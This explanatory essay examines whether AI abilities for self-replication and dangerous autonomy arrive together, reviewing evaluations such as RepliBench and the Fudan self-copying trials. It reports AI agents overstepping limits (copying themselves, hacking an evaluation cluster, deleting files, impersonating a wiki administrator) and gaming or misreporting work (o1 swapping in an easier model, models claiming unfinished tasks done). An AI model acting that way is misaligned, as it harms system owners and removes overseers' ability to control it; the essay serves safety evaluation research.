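# Do the AI capabilities needed for autonomous replication and for dangerous autonomy arrive together, and will defences lag behind them?

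## What are autonomous replication and dangerous autonomy?

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to set up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. Dangerous autonomy is a broader term for any ability to pursue a harmful course of action over many steps without human direction, whether or not the system copies itself. AI safety researchers worry about both because people usually stop misbehaving software by finding the machine it runs on and switching it off, which works only if somebody knows where the machine is and still controls it.

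The first question is whether the same models acquire both abilities at about the same time or one well before the other. The second concerns defence lag, the time between a capability becoming available to attackers and an adequate defence being in place. The order of arrival affects this lag. If models could copy themselves long before they could do much else, the first copies loose on the internet would probably be clumsy, and security teams would get some practice on them. If copying came last, the first model to replicate itself would already be good at hacking.

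### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a second program, the harness, which passes it information and carries out the actions it writes down. The model and harness together make an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC Evals, now called METR), describes how such an agent works. The harness, which the report calls scaffolding, sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it can take. The model writes its next action, such as a command for a Linux machine. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text the model sees next. This repeats until the agent finishes, gives up or gets stuck in a loop.

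The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers under their control and sell access to the models over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, such as one from the Qwen family.

A working copy of an AI agent needs more than the model's weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, lists three things that must reach the new machine: the prompt that holds the agent's instructions, the weights, and the harness. The machine also needs software that runs the model, and graphics processors with enough memory to hold it. The largest Qwen model in the study, at 122 billion parameters, needed two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while a 27-billion-parameter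 one fitted on a single processor. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives much the same list (weights, application code and runtime environment) and adds that the whole system must function without human supervision.

An "AI worm" could carry its weights to a new machine or download them again from a public site, according to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Air and colleagues saw some of their agents download the weights without being prompted to. Some agents can spread without copying weights at all. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source framework that calls a language model. Copying the text files is far easier than moving a large model, but the copy depends on outside resources, and if another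 company hosts the model, that company can presumably cut it off.

In some tests of self-replication, the agent installs a different model rather than copying itself. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so when Air and colleagues tested them, the agents installed a Qwen model. Similarly, Anthropic ran experiments with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that takes up more than a terabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller Llama model on each target. An agent that installs another model has shown most of the skill needed to replicate, but it has not shown that the installed model could continue the process, which a chain of copies requires.

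### The parts of replication

The most widely used breakdown comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025. The institute (AISI for short) adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an unwanted event and works back to everything that must happen first. It arrived at four requirements:

- Obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power to run new copies. One test has the agent open an account with a cloud provider, complete with simulated email and SMS checks.
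- Obtaining the weights: getting the model's own file out of a controlled environment, against security measures of varying strength.
- Deploying on a machine: installing the model and its harness so that they run. In the hardest version the copy must then do the same again on a further machine.
- Persisting there: keeping access to the new machine and avoiding a return to human control for extended periods.

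AISI scored the parts separately, and models of the time managed many of them but not all. According to the institute, an agent that cannot do the parts probably cannot replicate, but one that can do every part may still fail to put them together. For example, an agent that completes each of four steps 80% of the time will complete all four only 41% of the time if failures are independent, and real attempts have many more steps. This is why end-to-end tests, in which a single run must complete everything, are important.

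The older phrase is "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment and colleagues counted a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it could make money, turn the money into computing power, install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems while improving itself, and recognise when a strategy had failed and switch to another. This last ability is the "adaptation" in ARA. An ordinary computer worm also copies itself between machines, but only under conditions its programmer foresaw, whereas an agent capable of ARA would try something else when it met an unfamiliar system or a closed account. They judged that the four agents of 2023 were far from capable of ARA.

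ARA did not include stealing the weights, because a thief or a leak might make them available anyway, and the threshold should still be useful for judging risk in that case. Theft hardly matters for open-weight models, whose weights are already public. Anthropic later put more emphasis on attack in its version of ARA, which, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), included exploiting software vulnerabilities, deceiving people and surviving when nobody steps in to stop the model.

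So a claim that some model "can replicate" depends a good deal on whose definition it meets.

| What the agent must do | AI Security Institute | Kinniment and colleagues | Air and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get money or computing power | Yes | Yes, both | Takes over a machine by hacking it |
| Get weights out of a guarded place | Yes | No | No; the weights lie on the starting machine |
| Install a working copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
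| Hold on to the new machine | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Change strategy after a failure | Not a separate part | Yes | Not a separate requirement |
| Improve itself | No | Yes | No |

### The parts of dangerous autonomy

No comparable official breakdown of dangerous autonomy exists, but four abilities come up again and again.

The other capabilities depend on the ability to work for long periods without supervision. Researchers usually express this ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, normally 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. A long time horizon is a concern because most serious harm takes many steps, though it is not harmful in itself and customers pay for it.

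Cyber attack is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's systems. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates breaking in (entering a system without permission) from breaking out (leaving the environment meant to hold the agent). Sourbut considers both to have already happened, but full escape and insider infiltration to be still hypothetical.

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of making better AI systems. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, which Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes as AI systems building, testing and improving themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is the company's own figure, and the share of code Claude typed is a poor measure of how much of the research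 it did.

Finally, an AI may act against its operator's wishes. One form is sabotage, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discusses as a risk of autonomous actions that contribute to later catastrophes. Another is the "rogue deployment", in which agents inside an AI company run without the company's permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive for such behaviour to training that rewards models for appearing to have solved the problem, by whatever means they find, and cites METR's observation that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

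A human criminal can direct an agent to do any of this. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect runaway agents from public information, excludes those cases and profiles only AI systems outside human control. The distinction is sensible but hard for outside observers to apply, because a person may release an agent and then lose control of it or abandon it.

### Harm without copying, and copying without harm

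AI agents can cause harm without replicating. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, recounts that they also made edits under a name that closely imitated an administrator's. He describes no agent copying itself, but the wiki's owners still lost control of their site.

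Replication is also not sufficient for dangerous autonomy. Large online services routinely start extra copies of a program when traffic rises and shut them down when it falls, which is known as load balancing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses this as a test scenario in which the agent must keep a model available under changing load, and making copies is a normal way to do so. An agent that stays within its quota, on machines its operator owns, has replicated without harming anyone. It becomes a problem when the agent ignores the quota. Even a copy that escaped control might be no worse than a particularly malignant spam bot, which is the low end of the AI Security Institute's range of comparisons. The high end is costly cyberattacks.

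Copying mostly changes how large a harm can grow and how hard it is to end. Air and colleagues observe that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the end state as a self-sustaining population that outlives the task it was deployed for and runs without authorisation. Kinniment and colleagues had argued earlier that once copies can multiply outside human control, evaluators have to consider what thousands or millions of them could do with years of running time, and that even fairly low-tech crimes such as blackmail become serious at that scale.

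### Capability and propensity

Capability is whether a system can do something when it tries, and propensity is whether it tries without being told to. Nearly all replication tests measure capability, and researchers have to take steps to keep propensity from affecting the results. In 2023 the models often refused the more dubious tasks, so Kinniment and colleagues had human overseers overwrite each refusal and let the run continue. In one simulated phishing attack, they overwrote ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. Air and colleagues told their agents to hack and replicate, and excluded refusals from the success rates, which removed 46 of 82 runs with GPT-5.4. A published success rate therefore measures how often the model succeeds when it cooperates, and predicting what it would do in ordinary use requires different evidence.

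Tests never perfectly separate what a model can do from what it is willing to do. The AI Security Institute found that some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, and others noticed they were in a simulation and then refused. A low score can therefore mean that a model was unable to do the task or that it avoided it.

How much propensity matters depends on who starts the process. Air and colleagues distinguish a person deliberately releasing a self-replicating agent from an agent replicating on its own initiative. Capability is enough in a deliberate release, because the person supplies the motive, but an agent acting alone needs both. In 2025 the AI Security Institute thought that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motive, might be preventing models from gaining independence from oversight. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers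 finally sounds the alarm*, instead emphasise propensity when they discuss the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which agents under test at OpenAI took over the cluster running their evaluation. They say the hack nearly followed the course of an AI takeover attempt and differed mainly in the agents' propensity, since the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

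### Three hypotheses about the order

The capabilities needed for autonomous replication and for dangerous autonomy might arrive together, because copying a model onto a new machine and carrying out a long cyber attack both involve writing code, planning, and recovering from errors. A jump in success rates on both tasks within a single model generation would support this. A correlation over the years would be weak evidence, because newer models are better at almost everything. The evidence would be stronger if, among models of similar general ability, the ones that replicate best were also the best at hacking and the most reliable on long tasks.

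The capabilities needed for replication might arrive before those needed for dangerous autonomy. Installing an open-weight model is a documented routine, and ordinary worms have spread for decades without any intelligence. A model that completed the whole replication chain but still failed at day-long projects or original research would support this hypothesis. The best place to look for such a model is among small ones. Zhou and Freeman report that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to reach the level needed for a simplified end-to-end test by the end of 2026.

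Other forms of dangerous autonomy might instead come first, and replication later because it is harder. This was a common expectation in 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) put the time horizon needed for autonomous replication at weeks, when GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. The hypothesis would be supported if agents could break into real systems and work unsupervised for long periods, yet failed when told to replicate. They must be told to replicate because a lack of skill is not the only possible reason that no self-sustaining population of agents has been found on the internet. Agents could equally lack a motive, or their weights could be well guarded.

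Whether the capabilities arrive together may also depend on how replication is defined. AI systems could be able to copy an open-weight model onto an undefended machine, when instructed to, long before they can earn money, replace lost machines and stay ahead of people trying to shut the copies down. Both are called replication, but a test of the easy kind gives little evidence about when the hard kind will arrive.

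## Do both need code generation, planning and an understanding of software architecture?

Both mostly do need these skills. An agent that copies itself, one that breaks into a company's network and one that does AI research all have to write working code, complete a long series of steps, and understand how the software they work with fits together. This overlap is the main argument that the capabilities will arrive together, but it isn't a very strong one. Each activity also has its own requirements, and two tasks that use exactly the same skills can become feasible months or years apart if one has many more steps.

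### Code generation

Language models could write short programs on request long before they could replicate. Replication takes robust code generation, because the code has to work on a machine the agent has never seen. If the code fails, perhaps because the machine lacks a program the agent expected or has an incompatible version, the agent has to notice and fix the problem without help.

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues told a Claude agent to make sure its harness would restart if it stopped. The agent discovered that a standard command was missing and found another way to do the same thing. But it guessed where the harness was instead of checking, so its restart script pointed to the wrong place.

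*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) examines 63 failed runs by older and newer models. The newer models adapted to their mistakes, while the older ones tended to repeat whatever had just failed. Agents still struggled in messy environments, where they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information.

An agent gets much better feedback on some parts of replication than on others. After installing a model on a new machine, it can send the copy a question and see whether it answers. Staying on that machine for months is harder to check, because an owner who notices something odd may give no sign before wiping the disk. So an agent could be robust enough to install copies well before it is robust enough to keep them running. Feedback is similarly uneven across the tasks involved in dangerous autonomy. An attempt to break in usually works or fails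 at once, whereas a researcher may wait weeks to learn whether an idea was good.

### Planning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). An agent on a long task needs both. It also has to keep track of what it has done and change the plan when it stops working.

The agents of 2023 were better at making plans than at carrying them out. In Kinniment and colleagues' phishing test, the agent made a reasonable plan to research the target, write an email, build a login page and find somewhere to host it. But it didn't tell the helper agent doing the research which university the target attended, so the helper researched someone else with the same name. Later the agent got stuck repeatedly clicking the wrong thing on a hosting company's sign-up page.

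Execution is difficult for models even when there is nothing to plan. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models that wrote out their reasoning did far better. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4, another leading model from the same year, managed 432. The researchers point out that improvement on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real tasks have steps that vary in difficulty and often allow several correct plans.

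A well-designed harness can make up for some of this weakness. When Air and colleagues tested open-weight models, they had one agent break in and a second do the copying, so that neither would run out of context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A person who deliberately releases an agent could do the same, but an agent acting on its own has to use the harness it already has or write a better one.

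### Architecture understanding

Knowing how a software system fits together covers two rather different kinds of knowledge.

To copy itself, an agent must know which files hold its weights, which program runs them, and where its harness is. The Claude agent from 2023 also did badly at this. While testing its restart script, it issued a command to stop a program with "scaffolding" in its name. The test machine held only a dummy harness, but according to Kinniment and colleagues, the agent would have shut itself down if the real one had been running there. The problem was still present in 2026. For the largest Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested, success dropped most at the step of finding the model's own files, after the agent had taken over the target. This step involved a handover from one agent to another, so poor communication may have contributed as much as poor understanding.

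To attack someone else's network, an agent needs to understand a system that it has never seen and that the owner may have set up to hinder intruders. Knowing its own software helps very little, because every victim's network is different. An open-weight model, by contrast, runs on publicly documented programs that are much the same on every machine, so an agent can learn that setup once and reuse it. AI research falls somewhere in between, since the agent works on systems that resemble itself but has to find its way around a large private codebase.

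In closed models, the capabilities needed for self-replication and for dangerous autonomy mostly overlap, so they should arrive close together. A Claude agent trying to copy its own weights would have to understand Anthropic's infrastructure and get past its security, which would take a difficult cyber attack. An open-weight model can replicate without that attack, so there is much less reason to expect the capabilities to arrive together.

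### What else each activity needs

| Requirement | Autonomous replication | Cyber attack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust code generation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-step planning | Yes; far more for survival than for one copy | Yes | Yes, often over weeks |
| Understanding its own software | Yes | No | Useful |
| Understanding someone else's system | Only to steal machines or weights | Yes | Yes, the laboratory's code |
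| Money and identity checks | Only to rent machines | Seldom | No; the laboratory pays |
| Access to weights | Yes | No | Yes, to train or alter a model |
| Suitable hardware | Enough memory to run the model | Little beyond what the agent already runs on | Often a large cluster |
| Research judgement | No | Little | Yes |

People expect the three activities to arrive together because of the requirements in the top rows, but those in the bottom rows might make them arrive at different times. An activity becomes possible only when its last requirement is met. Suppose, for illustration, that models become good enough at all the shared skills in 2026, at passing identity checks in 2027 and at research judgement in 2029. Replication on rented machines would then arrive in 2027 and automated research in 2029, even though they share most of their requirements. Barring coincidence, two activities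 arrive together only if they share the last requirement to be met.

In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread themselves and take model weights from poorly secured systems. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Passing identity checks has little to do with hacking or research, so if that were the last obstacle, replication would arrive independently of those skills. Keeping a system running despite faults is useful for almost any long task, so if that were the last obstacle, an agent that overcame it would probably become more dangerous in other ways too.

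An agent can also get around some of the requirements for replication. It can steal computing power instead of paying for it, and a human accomplice with a bank account can pass the identity check. The AI Security Institute expected replication to become possible soon if models improved in the weak areas or had human help. When replication becomes possible therefore depends on the easiest route available. Research judgement can't be bypassed in this way, because a human who supplies it is doing the hardest part of the research, and the AI is no longer working autonomously.

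The difference between necessary and sufficient conditions also affects how to read test results. OpenAI's earlier risk framework, quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, set its critical level at a model that could replicate profitably in the wild, steal its own weights past current security, or do AI research fully autonomously. Any one of these was enough to reach that level, so the framework did not depend on their arriving together. But OpenAI tested for "necessary substeps" instead of complete tasks. Kinniment and colleagues similarly chose their 12 tasks because they were fairly confident that an agent capable of replicating and adapting in the real world could do most or all of them. Failing such tests is therefore more informative than passing them, as with the AI Security Institute's tests of separate parts.

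### Does skill at one task carry over to others?

Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, a small set of replication tests, infer that general capability transfers to replication. They cite earlier work in which more capable models got further through the replication process.

The 2023 tests offer some evidence that replication draws mostly on general competence, though it comes from a single comparison. Kinniment and colleagues compared a pre-release version of GPT-4 with the version OpenAI launched, which had extra training for helpfulness and harmlessness. The launched version completed three more of the 12 tasks, although OpenAI had not trained it to replicate.

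The results from Raizada and colleagues fit their own claim poorly. They gave eight models five tasks, from copying a file within a folder to copying code into a neighbouring container (an isolated environment on the same machine). Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed two each. If only general capability mattered, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 should have done better than Flash. However, each model tried each task only once, and the researchers do not report refusals, so GPT-5 may have declined some of the tasks. They also left out earning money, which they consider central to more persistent forms of replication, because it was too complicated to simulate. I would not put much weight on these scores as evidence for or against the claim.

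A better argument for joint arrival comes from how Kinniment and colleagues designed their tests. They chose tasks with different obstacles because scores on closely related tasks would all jump at once when a single ability improved. If poor error recovery is what holds back replication, hacking and research, for example, better error recovery could enable all three. Whether abilities do rise together across models is a statistical question, and answering it would take data from many more models than these.

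### The arithmetic of chains

If a task has *n* independent steps that each succeed with probability *p*, and any failure ends the attempt, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Number of steps | 80% success per step | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 8 | 17% | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 3% | 19% | 44% | 85% |
| 50 | Below 0.01% | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

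A model that completes each step of an eight-step task 80% of the time will complete the whole task about one time in six, and at 95% per step it will succeed about two times in three. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task. Suppose five successive models have success rates per step of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. On an eight-step task they succeed 0.4%, 1.7%, 6%, 17% and 43% of the time. An evaluator who gives each model 20 attempts will probably see no successes from the first two models, about one from the third, three from the fourth and nine from the fifth. Each model improved on the one before by the same amount per step, but the evaluator could easily conclude that the last two had acquired some new ability.

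Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate *s*. This is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the model's accuracy per step. For a 50% success rate, that is about 3 steps at 80% accuracy, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. Raising accuracy by only four percentage points, from 95% to 99%, makes the feasible task about five times longer.

This is also why AI can become capable of two tasks at different times even when they use the same skills. An eight-step task reaches 50% success when the failure rate per step falls to about 8%, but a 50-step task needs it to fall to about 1.4%. If the failure rate halves every year, AI reaches 50% success on the longer task about two and a half years after the shorter one. If it halves every four months, the gap is about ten months. Copying a model onto an undefended machine takes far fewer steps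 than keeping a population of copies running for a year, so faster progress would shorten the gap between these two capabilities but not eliminate it.

Real steps vary in difficulty. Eight steps with an 80% success rate each give an overall success rate of 17%, while seven steps at 99% and one at 20% give 19%. Although these overall rates are similar, raising the weak step to 99% in the uneven case lifts overall success to 92%, whereas raising one step to 99% in the even case lifts it only to 21%. An evaluator needs the scores for separate steps as well as the end-to-end result to tell which case applies.

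Replication can also tolerate more failure than most tasks. An agent that succeeds 17% of the time but can try ten machines produces 1.7 copies on average. The population grows if the copies are as capable as the original and the failed attempts don't lead someone to shut it down. A company would be unlikely to accept a research agent that failed five times out of six.

### Do failures behave independently?

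The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that recovers from errors does much better. In the eight-step task with an 80% chance of success per step, suppose the agent notices every failure and gets one more try at the step, with the same chance as before. Its success rate per step rises to 96%, and it completes the whole task 72% of the time instead of 17%. If it notices only half of its failures, it completes the task 36% of the time. Recovery works only for mistakes that the agent can see and undo, which include most failed installations but not setting off an alarm.

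Mistakes may also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier answers in a conversation so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models did worse the more errors the history contained, and this was true of larger models too. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not get worse, even when every previous answer was wrong. The effect matters only in tasks where the first error isn't fatal, because the agent then has to repair its mistake while it is more prone to making another.

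Correlated failures also change the result. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of steps on average because it completes every step on four machines out of five and none on the fifth. It then finishes 80% of its attempts, rather than the 17% expected if steps failed independently, but trying again on the fifth machine is useless. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each give an 89% chance of at least one success, but the chance stays at 20% if the outcome depends entirely on the target and all ten attempts are at the same one. Copies of one model probably share its blind spots, so a thousand copies attacking one well-defended network may be little better than one, though a thousand attacking different networks will still find the weak ones.

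METR's own data contain much of this clustering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of models that attempted the same task several times. All the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

How success falls with task length is still in dispute. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model fitted METR's results reasonably well, and Ord took this as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Under this model, the time horizon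 at 80% success should be about a third of the horizon at 50%. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found the 80% horizon to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that for every AI model, the chance of failing in the next minute fell as the task continued. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and worse on short ones. But two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time. Ord concludes that estimates at such high reliability are deeply uncertain.

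Zhao objects that these curves cannot show a falling failure rate, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of each, it completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 70% success at one hour would give only 24% at four, so the failure rate appears to fall with time even though it is constant within every task. Zhao therefore looks at how often repeated runs of the same task agree, and finds no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the rate seems if anything to rise. This apparent rise depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and in the newer data it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR had timed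 people doing. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics.

Zhao suggests settling the matter by running the same task at several lengths. Replication would suit this test because evaluators could ask an agent to make a chain of one, two, four or eight copies on identical machines and see whether success falls as the formula predicts.

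## How well did models perform the separate steps of replication up to 2025?

In 2023 models failed most of the tasks that evaluators considered necessary for replication. By the summer of 2025 the two best models had success rates above 60% on a set of simplified tests. By then, some open-weight models small enough to run on a good home computer had also made working copies of themselves in places the researchers had already given them access to.

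### Tests of single tasks, 2023 and 2024

Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on their 12 tasks. Three of the agents used GPT-4 and one used Claude. One of the easiest tasks was finding a password in a machine's files, and one of the hardest was downloading an open-weight model and training it to handle longer texts. Three tasks involved replication more directly: installing the open-weight model GPT-J on a cloud server, writing a new agent, and making the harness restart automatically. Each agent tried each task once, and a person judged the result. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

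Models often failed on details that a person would find simple. In the phishing test, the agent needed a copy of a university's login page, but it built the page from a summary of the real one, and the result was unconvincing. It also tried to sign up for web hosting with a made-up email address, although the researchers had given it an email account.

With one attempt per task, the results can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds one time in five. The agents were also quite basic, and Kinniment and colleagues thought better harnesses or extra training could improve them considerably. They warned that their tests couldn't rule out replication by the next generation of models.

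Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities* (2024), tested Gemini 1.0 models for "self-proliferation", their term for running a network of agents, acquiring resources and self-improving. One task was to install Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on a cloud machine and have it answer a question. Another was to write a worm that would use a language model to spread between undefended machines on the same network. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* quotes DeepMind's observation that the worms were not trivial programs, but guessed at each target's weakness instead of investigating it and contained logic errors. The worms also relied on a model that someone else hosted.

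OpenAI gave its o1 model a similar installation task. Some runs appeared to pass, but OpenAI didn't count them after finding that o1 had left major parts of the task undone and, in several runs, had installed an easier model than the one it was told to use. Anthropic attributed the failures of its Claude 3 models mostly to a lack of persistence, invented details, poor debugging and simple mistakes.

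### Complete copies

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University in Shanghai, thought these tests underestimated the models. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Their harness made the model list what it didn't yet know and plan three steps ahead. They told each agent to replicate itself and then left it alone. A trial counted as a success only if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10.

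This test was harder than the earlier ones in one respect, because the agents had to copy themselves instead of installing another model. Each copy could therefore, in principle, make another. Pan and colleagues also told some agents to pass the instruction on to their copies. They report that this worked with both models but don't give a success rate.

In other respects the test was much easier. The researchers first had agents copy themselves between two machines on a local network, but for safety they ran the repeated trials on one isolated machine. That machine already had most of the software a copy would need, and the agent's own folder contained its weights and the scripts that started the model and the harness. An agent that found both scripts and chose free ports (the numbered channels through which programs communicate) had completed most of the task.

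The agents could recover from errors. In one successful run, Qwen tried three standard tools for checking whether a port was free, but the machine had none of them. It then wrote its own program, which took about seven rounds to get right. Checking another port later took only two rounds.

Several failures happened because the agent poorly understood its own software. In three trials the Llama agent didn't know how to replicate. In some of these it didn't realise that the copy needed a running model, so it either kept trying to get an answer from a copy without one or started a dummy server instead of a model. Another agent suspected that two programs were competing for a port and stopped the one running its own model, which ended the run.

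With only ten trials per model, a gap as large as the one between 5 and 9 successes would appear about one time in seven even if the two models were equally good at replicating. So the results show that both models could do the task, but they are weak evidence that Qwen was better.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the Fudan group's larger study from March 2025, tested 32 models with ten trials each. This time the agent had to copy itself into a separate container on the same server, which meant logging in to a service that allocated the container, transferring its files, installing any missing software and starting the copy. The researchers deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list. Eleven models succeeded at least once. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B succeeded in 70% of trials, and Qwen2.5 14B, which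 can run on a mid-range computer, succeeded in 30%. Some of the other 21 models may sometimes succeed too, since a model with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials.

These success rates also correlated with scores on LiveBench, a general test of language models, at 0.71 for language skills, 0.70 for coding and 0.69 for the overall score. These correlations are too close together to show that any one skill matters more than general ability. Better models recovered from errors more often. Llama 3.3 70B overcame about 90% of the obstacles it met, and Mistral Large overcame about twice the share that the smaller Mistral Nemo did, which never replicated.

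Some agents also coped with harder conditions. When the researchers removed software from the target, occupied its ports or filled its disk, Qwen2.5 72B installed what was missing, stopped other programs and deleted files to make room. Stopping programs and deleting files on someone else's machine would have done damage even if the copying had failed.

### Did the copies cross a red line?

Pan and colleagues concluded that AI had crossed a red line. Critics thought this claim too strong, mainly because the agents already had access to the copy's destination. In the first study's repeated trials, the destination was the machine the agents were running on. In the second study, the instructions included the login service's address and credentials. No agent had to earn money, break into anything or prove its identity. Of the AI Security Institute's four requirements for replication, the researchers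 supplied the computing power and the weights, and the agents did the installation. The main trials didn't test the fourth, whether a copy could survive for long.

Whether the agents crossed a red line depends on how the line is defined. Kinniment and colleagues' definition includes making money and obtaining computing power, which these agents didn't do. The Fudan researchers cite a statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The agents needed little assistance once a trial began, but a human had asked them to make the copy and given them somewhere to put it.

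Pan and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might have to obtain its own resources, and left that harder test to future work. The later Fudan paper argues that agents could realistically have free access to other machines, because people give them access to manage servers and they may find passwords in files. This is a fair point about agents with an administrator's permissions. But operators can still find and delete copies on their own servers, so copying itself there does not put an agent beyond human control.

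The Fudan studies are still evidence about the order in which capabilities arrive. Their models ranked below o1 on public leaderboards, yet they made working copies of themselves, while o1 failed to install Mistral 7B properly. The harness and ready-made scripts probably explain the difference, since there is little reason to think the weaker models were better at engineering. A model evidently doesn't have to be among the best to copy itself when it has the computing power, weights and instructions. This supports the hypothesis that easy replication comes before most other forms of dangerous autonomy, but we can infer little from it about replication on the open internet.

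### RepliBench

Replication tests differ in how far the model must copy itself. The hardest level of SOCK, the small benchmark by Raizada and colleagues, is similar to the second Fudan study in that both involve copying from one container to a neighbouring one, but the Fudan agents had to move a whole working model. RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute published in April 2025, also tests copying across a network of machines, as well as the stages before and after copying.

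RepliBench has 20 families of tasks, most of them with easier and harder variants. The institute gives the total as 86 tasks in one place and 65 in another. To test whether agents can obtain resources, RepliBench has them set up a bitcoin wallet and send a payment, or forge an identity card with a matching selfie. To test persistence, it has them follow a fixed specification to build a system for controlling a network of machines. The tasks run in an isolated environment, with outside services such as cloud providers simulated where possible.

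The institute tested seven leading models. When allowed ten tries at each task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute counted only the hardest variants. TakeOverBench, a third-party site that tracks such tests, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the top RepliBench model, with an overall score of 68%.

The institute counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, a measure known as pass@10. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, but it would complete four such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, only about once in 40,000 runs. A model that always solved half the tasks in a family and never solved the other half would get about the same pass@10 score, 50%, despite being far more reliable.

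An agent can realistically try ten times to install a model, but it may not get a second try after setting off an alarm or submitting a bad forgery.

### Which steps held models back?

Models did well on RepliBench tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as navigating cloud providers' websites and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed the identity check completely. The table lists the main failures in RepliBench and the first Fudan study, with the skill or barrier behind each.

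| Where models failed | Skill or barrier | Would overcoming it make a model more dangerous in other ways? |
|---|---|---|
| Forging identity documents (AI Security Institute) | Outside barrier; image generation | Mostly for fraud |
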